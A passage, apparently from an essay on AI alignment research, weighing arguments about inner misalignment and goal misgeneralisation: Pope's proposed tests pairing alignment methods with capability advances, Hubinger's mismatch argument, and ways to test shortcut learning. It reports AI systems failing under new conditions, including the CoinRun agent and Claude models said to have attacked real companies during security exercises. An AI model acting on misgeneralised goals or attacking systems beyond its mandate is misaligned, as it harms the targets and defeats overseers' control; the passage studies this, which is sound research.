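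Pope prefers evidence from existing AI systems. He proposes combining an alignment method with a new way of making models more capable, then measuring whether the alignment method still works. His lists of eight alignment methods and eleven capability advances would give 88 such tests, and he expects that ordinary engineering could solve most of the problems they revealed. Kutasov and colleagues found that improvements in behaviour survived later reinforcement learning, which fits this expectation. But this is only a partial test, because the later training was meant to make the model harmless, not more capable.

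Hubinger and colleagues' original point needs only one clear case of a mismatch, and there are now examples from AI systems, so the point no longer depends on evolution. The CoinRun agent and the Claude models that attacked real companies during security exercises show what can happen when a finished system meets new conditions. We don't yet know how common or severe such failures will be in more capable systems. Hubinger does not think good behaviour today settles this. Writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Behaviour also can't settle whether a network is searching for ways to reach a goal, because Hubinger and colleagues define this by the network's internal workings.

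The claim that shortcuts are misfires in Lo's sense can also be tested with predictions made in advance. Researchers could list the features that always occurred together in training, predict which one a system relies on, and then test the system on cases where the features are separated. Brown and Young did something close to this when they used some of their agents' choices in mazes to predict the rest. If failures appeared mainly when the features were separated, that would support the claim. If failures were just as common in conditions that matched training, the system would have learned a bad rule, and premise 2 would be false.
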